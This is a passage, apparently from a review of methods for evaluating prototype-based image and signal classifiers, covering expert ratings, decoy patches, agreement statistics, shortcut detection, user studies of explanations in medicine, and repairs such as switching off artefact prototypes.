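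Choukali and colleagues trained the original ProtoPNet three times. The relevance of its malignant prototypes was 4 per cent in one network, 63 per cent in another and 71 per cent in the third. On average, the networks recognised 89 per cent of malignant test images. A researcher who trained only one network could have concluded either that ProtoPNet finds useful signs of cancer or that it finds none, depending on which one.

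A network's accuracy is also a poor guide to whether its prototypes are relevant. In another experiment, a ProtoPNet with one prototype per class classified about 85 per cent of images correctly, but the pathologists judged its malignant prototype irrelevant. With ten prototypes per class, accuracy stayed the same and eight of the ten were duplicates. The pathologists still judged the malignant ones irrelevant. Some of these rejections may be due to the standard ProtoPNet drawing method, which the study used to show the prototypes.

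Choukali and colleagues suspected that having only two classes was part of the problem, because a network can separate two classes by a simple background feature. They trained ProtoPNet on 2, 10 and 50 bird species and compared the prototypes for the same two albatross species. With 2 species the prototypes showed irrelevant regions, and with 50 they showed the birds. They then split each tumour class into subgroups of similar images and trained the network to tell the subgroups apart. With two subgroups per class, relevance rose from 64 to 72 per cent for benign prototypes and from 55 to 75 per cent for malignant ones. The bird evidence consists of only a few examples, but the idea is worth checking in medicine, where many networks are trained only to distinguish "healthy" from "diseased".

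A more accurate network can have worse prototypes. *ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) compared two networks that read electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The ProtoSSL network learns its prototypes from unlabelled ECGs and assigns them to diagnoses afterwards. The other learned its prototypes directly from labelled ECGs and was slightly more accurate, with an average area under the curve of 0.900 against 0.881.

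Seven final-year medical students judged prototypes from both networks. They accepted 91.4 per cent of ProtoSSL's prototypes as good examples of the diagnosis, and 66.4 per cent of the other network's. The reported p-value of 0.0156 (2/2⁷) is the lowest possible for this test with seven raters, so all seven students must have favoured ProtoSSL.

Song and colleagues think that training with labels may favour patterns that separate the diagnoses well but are less typical of them. They also note that students may prefer textbook examples, whereas an experienced cardiologist might accept an unusual form of the same abnormality. The result therefore supports a claim only about what these students recognise. Extending it to cardiologists would require cardiologists to repeat the ratings.

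### Separate questions for the prototype and the match

A prototype can be a textbook example of a disease and still be a poor match for the patient in question. Song and colleagues therefore asked separately whether each prototype was a good example of the predicted diagnosis and whether it was a convincing match for the new ECG. For one patient with a heart attack affecting the front of the heart, all seven students accepted ProtoSSL's prototype as a good example, while five accepted the other network's. However, six accepted ProtoSSL's prototype as a convincing match, while all seven accepted the other network's. A single question about the explanation as a whole would have missed this difference.

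Across all 20 patients, the students accepted 82.9 per cent of ProtoSSL's matches and 67.9 per cent of the other network's. ProtoSSL led by 15 percentage points for matches, compared with 25 for prototypes.

In the mammography study, the radiologist accepted 20 of 30 matches, which gives a 95 per cent Wilson interval of 49 to 81 per cent. Carloni suggests that her idea of similarity draws on other kinds of examination and on past biopsy results, whereas the network was trained only on images and their diagnoses. Radiologists should therefore give a reason when they reject a match. "These are different kinds of tissue" is evidence against the match, while "I would not have compared these two" may only mean that the radiologist reads images differently from the network.

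In both breast studies, radiologists also rated the explanation as a whole. These ratings are hard to interpret because a low score could reflect a bad prototype, a bad match or a diagnosis the radiologist thinks is wrong.

### Asking for a description

Asking an expert to describe what a prototype shows reveals more than asking them to tick a box. Djoumessi and colleagues showed an ophthalmologist their five disease prototypes as patches, without the rest of the eye scan. She identified drusen, the fatty deposits that the network was trained to detect, in all five and described how the prototypes differed. One showed soft drusen, another typical drusen, and a third two drusen that were changing form. The last two showed drusen with thinning of the layer of cells above them, and one of these two prototypes also contained a dense substance.

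Annotations of the five source images confirmed that every patch came from a region with drusen. This is good evidence that the prototypes show a recognised sign, though with only five patches, the confidence interval for the success rate is 57 to 100 per cent. The study didn't show the ophthalmologist any random patches, so it is unclear how readily she would have found drusen in other parts of a diseased retina. It also didn't report a similar check of the five prototypes for healthy eyes.

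Published descriptions can serve as a fixed standard for comparison. The AudioProtoPNet paper compared the bird-sound network's prototypes for two species with a published account of their calls, using the five training recordings most similar to each prototype. Of the five mountain chickadee prototypes, one matched the bird's whistled song, two matched different parts of its "chick-a-dee" call and one matched its gurgling song. The fifth matched all three kinds of sound, so it had no single meaning.

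For the yellow-rumped warbler, one prototype matched the bird's most common call, two were redundant because both matched its song, and one matched mostly background noise. The comparison also showed that no prototype covered the warbler's flight and alarm calls or the chickadee's alarm and contact calls. Rating the prototypes one by one would not have revealed these gaps.

Anyone can repeat such a comparison, but the network's designers made this one themselves, chose the two species as illustrations and did not have an ornithologist rate the results. A published list also can't show whether a sound missing from it is an error or an undescribed call.

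### Designing the review

*Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (2019) reports that two independent cardiologists verified that its network had learned meaningful ECG patterns. Readers can't judge this claim without knowing what the cardiologists saw, which answers they could give and how many prototypes they rejected. The main choices in designing such a review are who the experts are, what they know, what they see and how they can answer.

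One expert can't show how much experts disagree. In the tomosynthesis study, one radiologist trusted 13 of 22 explanations and the other trusted 7. The paper credits validation to two authors from radiology departments, so the raters were apparently members of the team. Three or more outside experts, preferably from different institutions, would give stronger evidence. They should rate alone and discuss their answers only after the evaluator has recorded them.

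Experts should be blind to which network produced a prototype. Song and colleagues called the networks A and B and shuffled these names for every patient. Hiding the class at first also helps, because someone who has just read "malignant" will look for signs of cancer. The evaluator can ask which class the patch suggests, record the answer, then reveal the class and ask whether the sign is specific to it. Guessing would be right half the time with two classes and a quarter of the time with the four diagnoses in the ECG study. The similarity score should stay hidden too. Song and colleagues displayed it and asked the students to ignore it, which may be hard.

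An expert may find something sensible to say about almost any patch from a diseased patient. The evaluator can measure this tendency by mixing in decoys, which are random patches of the same size from images of the same class. When the expert is judging whether a prototype matches a region of a new image, the decoy is the real prototype paired with a random region of that image.

A study of a network without prototypes shows why experts should also rate decoys. Gao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Morphology-based cytogenetic risk prediction in multiple myeloma from bone marrow smears*, trained a network to predict genetic abnormalities in a bone marrow cancer from microscope images. The network weights each cell, and two pathologists rated how plausible the most heavily weighted cells were as signs of the abnormality. These cells averaged 4.1 out of 5, while the decoys, random cells from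 the same patients, averaged 2.8. The meaningful result is the 1.3-point gap, because even random cells scored near the middle of the scale.

A small review may not detect a gap between how often experts accept prototypes and how often they accept decoys. If they accept 30 of 40 prototypes and 24 of 40 decoys, the difference is 15 percentage points. Its approximate 95 per cent interval runs from −5 to 35, so the review would not have shown that the prototypes are better than random patches.

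The answer form needs "neither" and "can't tell" as options. In the ECG study, the students made 280 direct comparisons between the two networks and answered "both" 85 times and "neither" 6 times. Forcing them to choose one network would have recorded 91 preferences they didn't hold.

The cases shown to experts should include wrong predictions, and the study should report the results for these separately. Gao and colleagues found an average plausibility of 4.5 for correct predictions and 3.6 for incorrect ones. Song and colleagues used only patients whom both networks had diagnosed correctly. This made the comparison between the networks fair, but they acknowledge that it may overstate the quality of the explanations a doctor would see in practice.

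As in the retraining test, the evaluator should first merge any duplicate prototypes.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose that two experts rate 40 prototypes as follows:

| | Expert B accepts | Expert B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A accepts | 22 | 5 | 27 |
| Expert A rejects | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Total | 27 | 13 | 40 |

They agree on 30 of the 40, or 75 per cent. But both accept most prototypes, so they would often agree even if each answered at random while keeping the same overall rate of acceptance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

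κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Each expert accepts 27 of 40, or 67.5 per cent. By chance, both would accept a prototype 0.675 × 0.675 = 45.6 per cent of the time, and both would reject it 0.325 × 0.325 = 10.6 per cent of the time. Expected agreement is therefore 56.1 per cent, and

κ = (0.75 − 0.561) / (1 − 0.561) = 0.43

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these experts achieved less than half of the possible agreement beyond chance. The 95 per cent interval is wide, roughly 0.12 to 0.74, because there were only 40 prototypes.

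Kappa also depends on how often the experts accept prototypes. If both had accepted 28 prototypes and both had rejected 2, with the same ten disagreements, raw agreement would still be 75 per cent but kappa would be only 0.13. A report should therefore include the full table, which also shows how much the conclusion depends on the rule for combining the answers. Both experts accept 55 per cent of the prototypes, but at least one accepts 80 per cent.

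Fleiss' kappa, which extends the idea to more than two raters, was 0.29 for the seven students in the ECG study. They answered "yes" to about 77 per cent of the questions about single prototypes and matches, which implies that two students gave the same answer about 75 per cent of the time. The students disagreed about many individual prototypes, even though all of them preferred ProtoSSL overall.

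Specialists' agreement on established signs gives a baseline for judging their agreement on prototypes. In *Finding Holes*, nine pathologists looked for a known pattern of prostate cancer on 88 slides. Each pathologist's average kappa with the others was between 0.35 and 0.62. A kappa of 0.43 for prototypes would fall within this range, so it wouldn't by itself show that the prototypes are unclear.

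Choukali and colleagues measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the three pathologists' ratings for each prototype. It averaged 0.67 for the original ProtoPNet and 0.54 for the version with two subgroups per class. This measure has to be read alongside the relevance score, because three ratings of 0 count as perfect agreement. For example, the pathologists disagreed less about the original network's malignant prototypes than about its benign ones (0.54 against 0.80), but they also rated the malignant ones less relevant.

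Experts also tend to agree less about unusual examples. In *Deep learning for multiclass tumor cell detection in histopathology slides*, five pathologists marked cancer cells in stomach tissue. The overlap between their marks, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.70 for typical cells of one type and 0.34 for atypical cells of the same type. Experts may therefore disagree about a prototype only because it is unusual.

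### Shortcut or discovery

After rating the tomosynthesis prototypes, one radiologist said that parts of the explanations did not fit the signs that radiologists learn, but added that "the computer probably reads in a different grayscale". So the network may have learned something irrelevant, or it may have detected a real difference that radiologists don't normally look for.

An expert's rejection can't settle whether an unfamiliar prototype is irrelevant or a discovery. If researchers discard every prototype that experts don't recognise, the rest can only confirm what the field already believes. But if they treat every strange prototype as a possible discovery, no result could count against the network. In the tomosynthesis study, the unfamiliar prototypes are more likely to be irrelevant, because the network had few patients to learn from and a balanced accuracy of only 70 per cent, though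 this doesn't prove that each one is meaningless.

The review form can let experts choose between "I recognise this sign", "I don't recognise it, but it could be part of the disease" and "this is an artefact". Only prototypes given the first answer have expert support. For those given the second, the link to the disease is a hypothesis to test.

Gao and colleagues re-examined eight cases in which the pathologists and the network had chosen mostly different cells. In three, the network had relied on cells with staining artefacts. In the other five, the pathologists reviewed the network's choices and agreed that these unusual cells were consistent with the genetic abnormality. So one network's unfamiliar choices can include both artefacts and plausible signs of the abnormality. The five agreements are weak evidence, however, because the pathologists knew which cells the network had chosen when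 they changed their minds. A stronger test would have new pathologists rate the same cells, mixed with decoys, without knowing which ones the network chose.

The next step is to find a feature of the unfamiliar prototype that people can measure without the network. The prototype's closest matches and the tests of colour, shape and texture can suggest what to measure. Gao and colleagues, for instance, measured the size of the nucleus relative to the rest of the cell. Among the cells that the network weighted most heavily, this ratio averaged 0.44 in patients with one genetic abnormality and 0.61 in patients without it. That difference fitted a known association, but another laboratory could use the same approach to check a new one.

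Researchers can then look for an ordinary cause, such as the scanner, the hospital or the way technicians prepared the sample. Suppose that an unfamiliar prototype matches 74 per cent of diseased patients and 26 per cent of healthy ones, in a study that used two scanners:

| | Diseased patients matched | Healthy patients matched |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner A | 144 of 160 (90%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Scanner B | 4 of 40 (10%) | 16 of 160 (10%) |
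| Both scanners | 148 of 200 (74%) | 52 of 200 (26%) |

Among patients examined on the same scanner, the prototype matches diseased and healthy patients equally often. It detects scanner A, which examined most of the diseased patients. If the prototype had still matched diseased patients more often within each scanner, the scanner could not have explained the difference, but something else might have, such as how patients lay on the table.

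An experiment gives stronger evidence than sorting existing data. Scanning the same patients on both machines would show whether the match depends on the patient or the machine. Researchers can also remove the suspected artefact from some images and add it to others. If the match appears whenever they add the artefact to a healthy patient's image, the prototype is a shortcut.

A real discovery should also hold in new patients, at hospitals that collect their images differently, with the measurement and threshold fixed in advance. A shortcut such as posture on the X-ray table may exist at every hospital, so researchers also need cases such as a diseased patient without the suspected artefact.

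Researchers should also check whether the feature is related to evidence that wasn't used in training, such as a laboratory test or the later course of the illness. They need to know when the feature appears, because a mark that appears only after treatment begins may predict the diagnosis perfectly but can't be an early sign of the disease. A plausible biological mechanism would strengthen the case, but only if it leads to a testable prediction, because people can usually think of a mechanism for a feature once they have seen it.

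Sometimes the labels are wrong. Before training their networks, Choukali and colleagues asked the three pathologists to check 1,995 tumour images, and all three judged 426 of the labels incorrect. In the bird recordings, a prototype of the yellow-rumped warbler's call closely matched a recording labelled as a brown creeper, a species with no similar call. That label may have been wrong, and an ornithologist could check by listening. An evaluator should have an expert check the label before deciding whether a surprising match is a shortcut or a discovery.

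Prototypes that show a recognised sign need some of the same tests. A radiologist may accept a prototype because earlier research has linked its spiky outline to cancer, but in a particular set of images the outline could also be sharper on one scanner than on another. Her approval supports the claim that the prototype shows a known sign of cancer, but researchers still have to compare images from both scanners to find out whether the network responds to the sign or to the scanner.

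## Testing whether people can tell good explanations from bad ones

A radiologist's approval of an explanation is evidence that it is good only if she would have rejected a bad one. People tend to look for signs that a conclusion is right and overlook signs that it is wrong (confirmation bias). Prototype explanations invite this bias because a viewer looking for a resemblance between two image patches of birds will usually find a shared colour or outline. Decoys can measure this tendency for single patches and matches, but whole explanations, including those of wrong predictions, need a separate test.

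### Explanations of wrong predictions

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 online studies with 50 people each. They tested ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and two methods that produce heat maps: Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions that mattered to an already trained network, and BagNet, which adds up evidence from small patches. They used the bird photographs for all four methods and hid the species names, so participants had to rely on the explanations.

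In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible species and chose the species they thought was correct, so random guessing would be correct 25 per cent of the time. The last column of the table covers only photographs that the network classified correctly.

| Method | Right predictions believed (%) | Wrong predictions believed (%) | Difference (points) | Correct choice out of four (%) |
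|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 19.6 | 54.5 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 3.2 | 33.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 5.2 | 71.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 18.0 | 45.6 |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. ProtoPNet's explanations helped somewhat, since participants believed right predictions more often than wrong ones, but ProtoTree's barely helped. The tree format was probably not the problem, because participants scored 86.5 per cent on a practice question about a simple decision tree. These figures are imprecise because participants differed widely. With ProtoPNet, they believed 53.6 per cent of wrong predictions, with a 95 per cent interval from about 43 to 64.

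Grad-CAM did best when participants could compare four explanations, but its explanations hardly helped them judge a single prediction. A doctor or scientist normally sees only the explanation for the model's chosen answer, so a good result in a side-by-side comparison may not carry over to practice. Grad-CAM's score in the distinction task fell to 26.4 per cent, about the level of guessing, on photographs that the network had misclassified. Kim and colleagues did not report the prototype models' scores separately for misclassified photographs.

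Participants valued the explanations anyway. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate in low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate in high-risk uses. Their ratings of how well they understood the method fell after they saw their scores. Whether users like an explanation or say they understand it is therefore weak evidence of whether they can use it.

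HIVE can't show how much of the misplaced belief came from the explanations, because it had no group that saw predictions without them. With the species names hidden, such a group would have had no basis for judging the predictions. The participants were also not bird experts, who might have noticed more of the errors.

### Prototypes, matches and decisions

In *On the interpretability of part-prototype based classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) object that HIVE's fine-grained ratings are unreliable when people interpret the scale differently, that HIVE hid the activation scores the models use, and that its rectangular boxes could include areas the prototype had not matched. The first objection matters less for the distinction task, where participants chose one of four options. The second is more serious, because a person can't follow a weighted sum without seeing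 how strong each match is.

Davoodi and colleagues compared six part-prototype methods on photographs of birds, cars, and seven groups of cats and dogs. As a baseline, they added ACE, which groups similar image segments into concepts but does not classify images. They outlined the area where the similarity map exceeded 70 per cent instead of drawing a box. In one experiment, online workers saw two prototypes and chose the one with the better highlighted patch, or answered "both" or "none". In another, workers had the same options when comparing two matches between a prototype and a new photograph.

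The third experiment tested whether people could follow the final decision. Workers saw the ten strongest matches, each with a relative score and a numbered class, and guessed which class the model had predicted. The researchers left out ACE, which makes no predictions, and ProtoTree, whose tree did not fit the format.

| Method | Acceptable prototypes (%) | Acceptable matches (%) | Model's prediction guessed (%) |
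|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 | 92.9 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 | 96.0 |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 | 48.8 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 | 89.9 |
| ACE | 53.3 | 30.6 | not tested |
| SPARROW, a ProtoPNet variant with more distinct prototypes | 51.8 | 36.7 | 85.4 |

People accepted nearly all of TesNet's prototypes but fewer than half of its matches, so a review that showed only the prototypes would have missed the problem. Kim and colleagues also found that people's judgements of similarity differed from the models' similarity scores, with a correlation of just 0.06 for ProtoTree.

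The instructions probably affected the first two columns. For prototypes, workers judged whether the highlighted part showed that the image was of a bird, a car or a lion. Any clear wing would pass, even if it could not distinguish one species from another. For matches, the instructions first told workers to select the more similar pair and only then offered "both", so some workers may have rejected an adequate match because the other was better. Workers also had to agree with the researchers on seven practice pairs before taking part, which may have excluded people with a different idea of a good explanation.

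The high scores in the last column are less impressive than they look. The display gave a class number for every prototype, so a worker could choose the number that appeared most often or had the highest scores without looking at the pictures. Davoodi and colleagues also used only photographs for which the model made the same prediction from the ten displayed prototypes alone. For ProtoPool, only 12 per cent of the bird photographs met this condition. The test shows that people can often work out a model's answer from a list of scores, but not that they can tell when the answer is wrong.

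A smaller study shows how much the result depends on the question asked. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) gave 15 people a "Guess who?" task using networks trained on everyday categories. Participants saw a set of prototypes and guessed which of ten classes it represented. They were right 98 per cent of the time for ProtoPNet and 55 per cent for ProtoTree.

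The participants then learned the class and judged each prototype separately. Only 27 per cent of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20 per cent of ProtoTree's counted as fully useful for identifying the class. The two ProtoPNet results are compatible because one or two clear pictures can be enough to identify the class, even if the rest are useless. Reporting only the 98 per cent would greatly overstate how useful the prototypes are.

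### Birds recognised by pictures of cars

Davoodi and colleagues noticed that TesNet could reach about 88 per cent accuracy on the cats and dogs with only one prototype per class, even though the prototypes looked very different from the regions they matched. They point out that a photograph is classified correctly if it is closer to the right class's prototype than to the others, even if the two don't look alike.

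Baniecki and Biecek replaced the prototypes of a bird classifier with pieces of cars. They started with a trained ProtoViT, searched a set of car photographs for the patches whose feature vectors best matched each bird prototype, replaced the prototypes with those vectors, and then fine-tuned the network. For comparison, they did the same with photographs of 13 kinds of bird that were not in the training data. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the usual bird photographs, averaged over five runs.

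| Backbone | Original bird prototypes | Prototypes from other birds | Prototypes from cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5 | 79.7 | 77.8 |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1 | 84.2 | 83.6 |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2 | 85.6 | 85.7 |

With the CaiT backbone, the network was about 85 per cent accurate using new prototypes from either birds or cars. In one example from another backbone, a bird's eye matched a car's headlight with a score of 3.23 out of 4. Other matches, such as blue feathers with blue paintwork, seemed to depend on colour.

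Evaluators can't validate the prototypes by measuring accuracy, because the final layer receives only similarity scores. If a car patch and a bird's wing have nearly the same feature vector, they produce nearly the same scores, and the network classifies equally well with either. The picture displayed beside the vector doesn't affect the calculation. Projection guarantees that the picture comes from a real photograph, but evaluators still have to check which photograph it comes from.

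The substitution was deliberate, so it doesn't show that ordinary training produces absurd prototypes. When Baniecki and Biecek used the car photographs in the projection step without their matching procedure, accuracy was only 68.6 to 77.1 per cent. Accidentally mixing up datasets would therefore probably lower accuracy enough for someone to notice.

In an explanation of a sparrow, prototypes from other birds would be much harder to spot than a headlight, since a small patch of brown feathers could come from many species. In medicine, the equivalent might be a patch of healthy tissue from another organ or a lesion from a different disease. Baniecki and Biecek did not measure how often viewers miss such a substitution, but the HIVE results suggest that many would. An evaluator can avoid relying on viewers by tracing every prototype to its source file and checking the label. That check wouldn't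 reveal the tampering during training mentioned earlier. Baniecki and Biecek showed that a network's explanations can hide such tampering.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

An explanation might help people make better decisions even if they can't judge it well. The most relevant clinical evidence on prototypes comes from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2024) presents a prototype network that sorts intensive care recordings into seizures, four seizure-like patterns and "other".

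Eight medical professionals classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with the network's help and once without. Three were randomly assigned to have help the first time and five the second. Average accuracy was 47 per cent without help and 71 per cent with it. All eight did better with help, including the three who had it first, so practice alone can't explain the result. For recordings of seizures, average accuracy rose from 45 to 65 per cent. This is strong evidence that the whole system helped these users.

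The improvement in participants' accuracy is not evidence that the prototypes helped, because the screen showed a similar prototype together with a bar chart of the network's predictions. A participant who ignored the prototype and copied the network's top prediction would also have improved, as long as the network was right more than 47 per cent of the time. Copying the same predictions could also explain why agreement between participants rose from 47 to 62 per cent.

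According to a Duke University news release carried by Medical Xpress (2024), the participants also did better than users of a similar "black box" algorithm in a previous study. That comparison can't isolate the effect of the explanation either, because the two studies may have used different people and recordings. The prototype network was also more accurate than the opaque network Barnett and colleagues compared it with, so its answers alone could have helped users more.

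The participants included a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors, but no EEG specialists. The study used recordings on which experts had largely agreed, so they were probably easier than the usual mix in intensive care. The results therefore do not show whether a specialist would benefit on a difficult recording.

To separate the effect of the explanation from that of the answer, an evaluator needs four conditions:

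| Condition | What participants see | What the comparison with the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The input only | |
| 2 | The input and the model's answer | The effect of the answer |
| 3 | The same, plus a typical example of the predicted class that an expert chose | The effect of seeing any good example |
| 4 | The same as condition 2, plus the model's own prototype explanation | The effect of the model's explanation compared with an ordinary example |

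The third condition matters because a non-specialist may benefit from any clear picture of a seizure, as they would from one in a textbook. If conditions 3 and 4 give the same results, the network's way of choosing prototypes has not improved the decisions. Comparing condition 4 with condition 2 measures the total benefit of the explanation over the answer alone.

Every condition that shows the model's answer should display the model's confidence in the same way. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 28 healthcare professionals on breast cancer decisions. High confidence scores increased their trust but made them rely on the system too much, which lowered their accuracy. A prototype display with prominent similarity scores could have the same effect.

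### Recent comparisons

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, a 2025 study of professional sleep scorers, uses part of this design by comparing transparent with opaque assistance. It also describes an earlier experiment on chest X-rays in which some physicians saw boxes around the important regions of the X-ray, while others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis, as a whole-image prototype model might display.

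When the advice was correct, physicians made the right diagnosis 92.8 per cent of the time with boxes and 85.3 per cent with prototypes. When it was wrong, they were right only 23.6 per cent of the time with boxes and 26.1 per cent with prototypes, a difference too small to show that either format protected them better from wrong advice. The experiment had 220 participants, far more than the EEG study, but radiologists had made the explanations by hand to simulate an AI system, so it tested the format rather than the explanations of a real prototype network. It also had no condition in which physicians saw the advice without an explanation, so prototypes may still have been better than no explanation.

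A newer clinical study, *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), is too small to settle the general question. It reports that diagnostic accuracy was 10 per cent higher with an interpretable assistant among eight participants from a nephrology (kidney medicine) group. The p-value was 0.619, so a difference this large could easily arise by chance. The study compared assisted with unassisted work, so even a clear improvement would not have shown whether the explanation or the assistant's answer helped.

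None of these studies shows that adding prototype explanations to the model's answer improves specialists' decisions. Specialists may have less to gain than other users. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* cites a study in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations, while experienced ones did not benefit significantly.

Users' average accuracy can also rise while they accept more of the model's wrong answers. Suppose a model diagnoses 80 of 100 cases correctly. When users see only the answer, they accept 80 per cent of its right answers and 60 per cent of its wrong ones. When they also see explanations, they accept 95 per cent of the right answers and 90 per cent of the wrong ones. If users find the right diagnosis in half of the cases where they reject a wrong answer, their overall accuracy rises from 68 to 77 per cent, but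 the number of wrong answers they accept rises from 12 to 18. A study should therefore report results separately for the model's right and wrong answers.

### A discrimination test

An evaluator can measure whether reviewers' approval means anything by mixing three kinds of explanation:

| Item | Model's prediction | Explanation shown |
|---|---|---|
| True | Right | The model's own |
| Swapped | Right | Other prototypes from the predicted class, which contributed little to this prediction |
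| Wrong prediction | Wrong | The model's own |

The swapped prototypes should come from the predicted class, or reviewers could reject them just because they show the wrong species or disease. The evaluator should confirm that deleting these prototypes from the calculation hardly changes the prediction. Boxes, scores and layout should look the same for all items. Each reviewer should see a given input only once, because seeing two explanations of the same input would reveal that one had been altered.

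Reviewers answer two questions about every item: whether the prediction is right, and whether the explanation shows what the model used. They should know that some explanations are false but not how many. Their answers give two scores:

Swap score = share of true explanations accepted − share of swapped explanations accepted

Error score = share of right predictions accepted − share of wrong predictions accepted

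The swap score uses reviewers' answers about the explanation, and the error score uses their answers about the prediction. The correct predictions used in the error score should be ones shown with true explanations. A reviewer who accepts everything scores zero on both. HIVE's participants had error scores of 19.6 points with ProtoPNet and 3.2 with ProtoTree.

Suppose that reviewers accept 34 of 40 true explanations (85 per cent) and 28 of 40 swapped ones (70 per cent). The swap score, which is the difference between these rates, is 15 points, with an approximate 95 per cent interval from −3 to 33. Because the interval includes zero, the reviewers may not be able to tell the two kinds of explanation apart at all. With 200 items of each kind and the same rates, the interval would run from about 7 to 23 points. Both intervals assume independent answers. If several reviewers judge the same items,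 the evaluator should instead calculate the interval by repeatedly resampling both reviewers and items.

Specialists may reject a wrong prediction because they can make the right diagnosis themselves. A second group should therefore judge the same predictions without explanations. If that group has an error score of 30 points and the group with explanations scores 32, the explanations have added only 2 points. Random assignment makes it less likely that one group has better diagnosticians.

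The evaluator can add harder items once reviewers pass the basic test. These can use patches from a class outside the training data, like Baniecki and Biecek's other birds, or show a true and a swapped explanation side by side, where guessing is right half the time. The side-by-side format removes the effect of a reviewer's tendency to say yes, but the Grad-CAM results suggest it may overstate how well people judge one explanation alone.

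A low swap score means that these reviewers' approval can't support a claim about what the model used, so that claim has to rest on the earlier tests of the model itself. Even high ratings of whole explanations by specialists should then be treated with caution. The explanations may still be faithful, since the model may use the displayed prototypes even if people can't recognise them. A low error score means that reviewers can't spot the model's errors, so the explanations shouldn't serve as a safeguard against those errors. This can happen even when the explanations are faithful, because a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction can look convincing.

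## Repairing, retesting and reporting a verdict

A failed test does not have to end the evaluation. The problem may be in the claim, the picture or the network, and the right response depends on which.

| Response | When it fits | What to test afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the claim | The explanation fails only on some kinds of input, such as dark photographs | The narrower claim, on inputs that played no part in choosing it |
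| Redraw the match | The network uses a small region, but the box misses it | The new picture, with the deletion and outside-the-box tests and a new expert review |
| Remove or replace a prototype | The prototype shows an artefact, and the others carry enough evidence without it | Accuracy, which matches now fix the prediction, and whether other prototypes contain the artefact |
| Retrain | Several prototypes share the fault, or the network can't manage without them | Everything, because any feature vector may have changed |
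| Stop using the explanation as evidence | The fault survives repair | The predictions alone |

Narrowing the claim is tempting because it is easy, but an evaluator who excludes every kind of input on which the explanation failed will always end up with a claim that fits the test data. Retraining can use masked images or adversarial examples, but the repairs below start from a person's judgement that a prototype is wrong.

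### Switching prototypes off

In a public collection of skin photographs, half the images of benign lesions contain a coloured calibration patch, and no image of a malignant lesion does. In *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023) trained PIP-Net on this collection and then pasted patches into malignant test images. They counted a prototype as patch-related if at least 20 per cent of the places it matched overlapped a patch, and found 43 such prototypes. They set the weights of these prototypes to zero, without retraining.

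| Test images | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.1 | 93.5 |
| Benign, with patches | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Malignant | 67.0 | 69.3 |
| Malignant, with a pasted patch | 9.1 | 65.7 |

The repair removed most of the fault with almost no downside. A pasted patch still lowers accuracy on malignant images by 3.6 points, perhaps because it covers something useful, or because prototypes below the 20 per cent cut-off still respond to it. Unlike most evaluators, the researchers knew about the shortcut beforehand and had outlines of the patches.

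The same repair worked less well on hip X-rays. Of the 42 prototypes that counted towards a fracture, 20 matched only images from a single view, which the hospital uses in the emergency room when a patient can't move. Immobile patients often have a broken hip, so the view predicts the label. After Nauta and colleagues switched off the prototypes for that view, PIP-Net gave zero scores to about half of the images taken that way, in effect abstaining. That is better than diagnosing a fracture from the type of X-ray, but the repaired network can't help with many of the patients most likely to have a fracture. It would need retraining to learn what a fracture looks like in that view.

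### Retraining with human feedback

Deleting a prototype and then retraining can bring the shortcut straight back, because another prototype is free to learn it. If the designers freeze the other prototypes and refit only the last layer, those that remain may be too poor to classify anything. Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, give these reasons for their own method, ProtoPDebug, which works in rounds:

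1. For each prototype, the software shows a person the training images that activate it most.
2. The person marks patches that show something irrelevant, and can also mark especially good ones.
3. The software cuts out the marked patches and adds their feature vectors to a forbidden list or a list to keep.
4. Retraining penalises prototypes that respond to forbidden patches and rewards those that respond to patches on the other list.
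5. The rounds continue until the person finds nothing more to forbid.

The main test with users covered five bird species. In each round, ten laypeople judged whether patches showed the bird or only background, and a patch was forbidden if 80 per cent of them called it background. They agreed on 96 per cent of answers and took about six seconds per image. The network's average F1 score rose from 0.56 to 0.69. This score is high only if the network finds most members of a class and raises few false alarms. It rose by 0.26 for each of two species and by 0.01 for another.

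The share of prototype activation that fell on the bird also rose, from 0.68 to 0.90. This is weaker evidence because, unlike the F1 score, it depends on the enlarged similarity map, which can put a match in the wrong place. Bontempelli and colleagues chose these five species because misleading backgrounds harmed the model's performance on them most, so the gains would probably be smaller across all 200 species.

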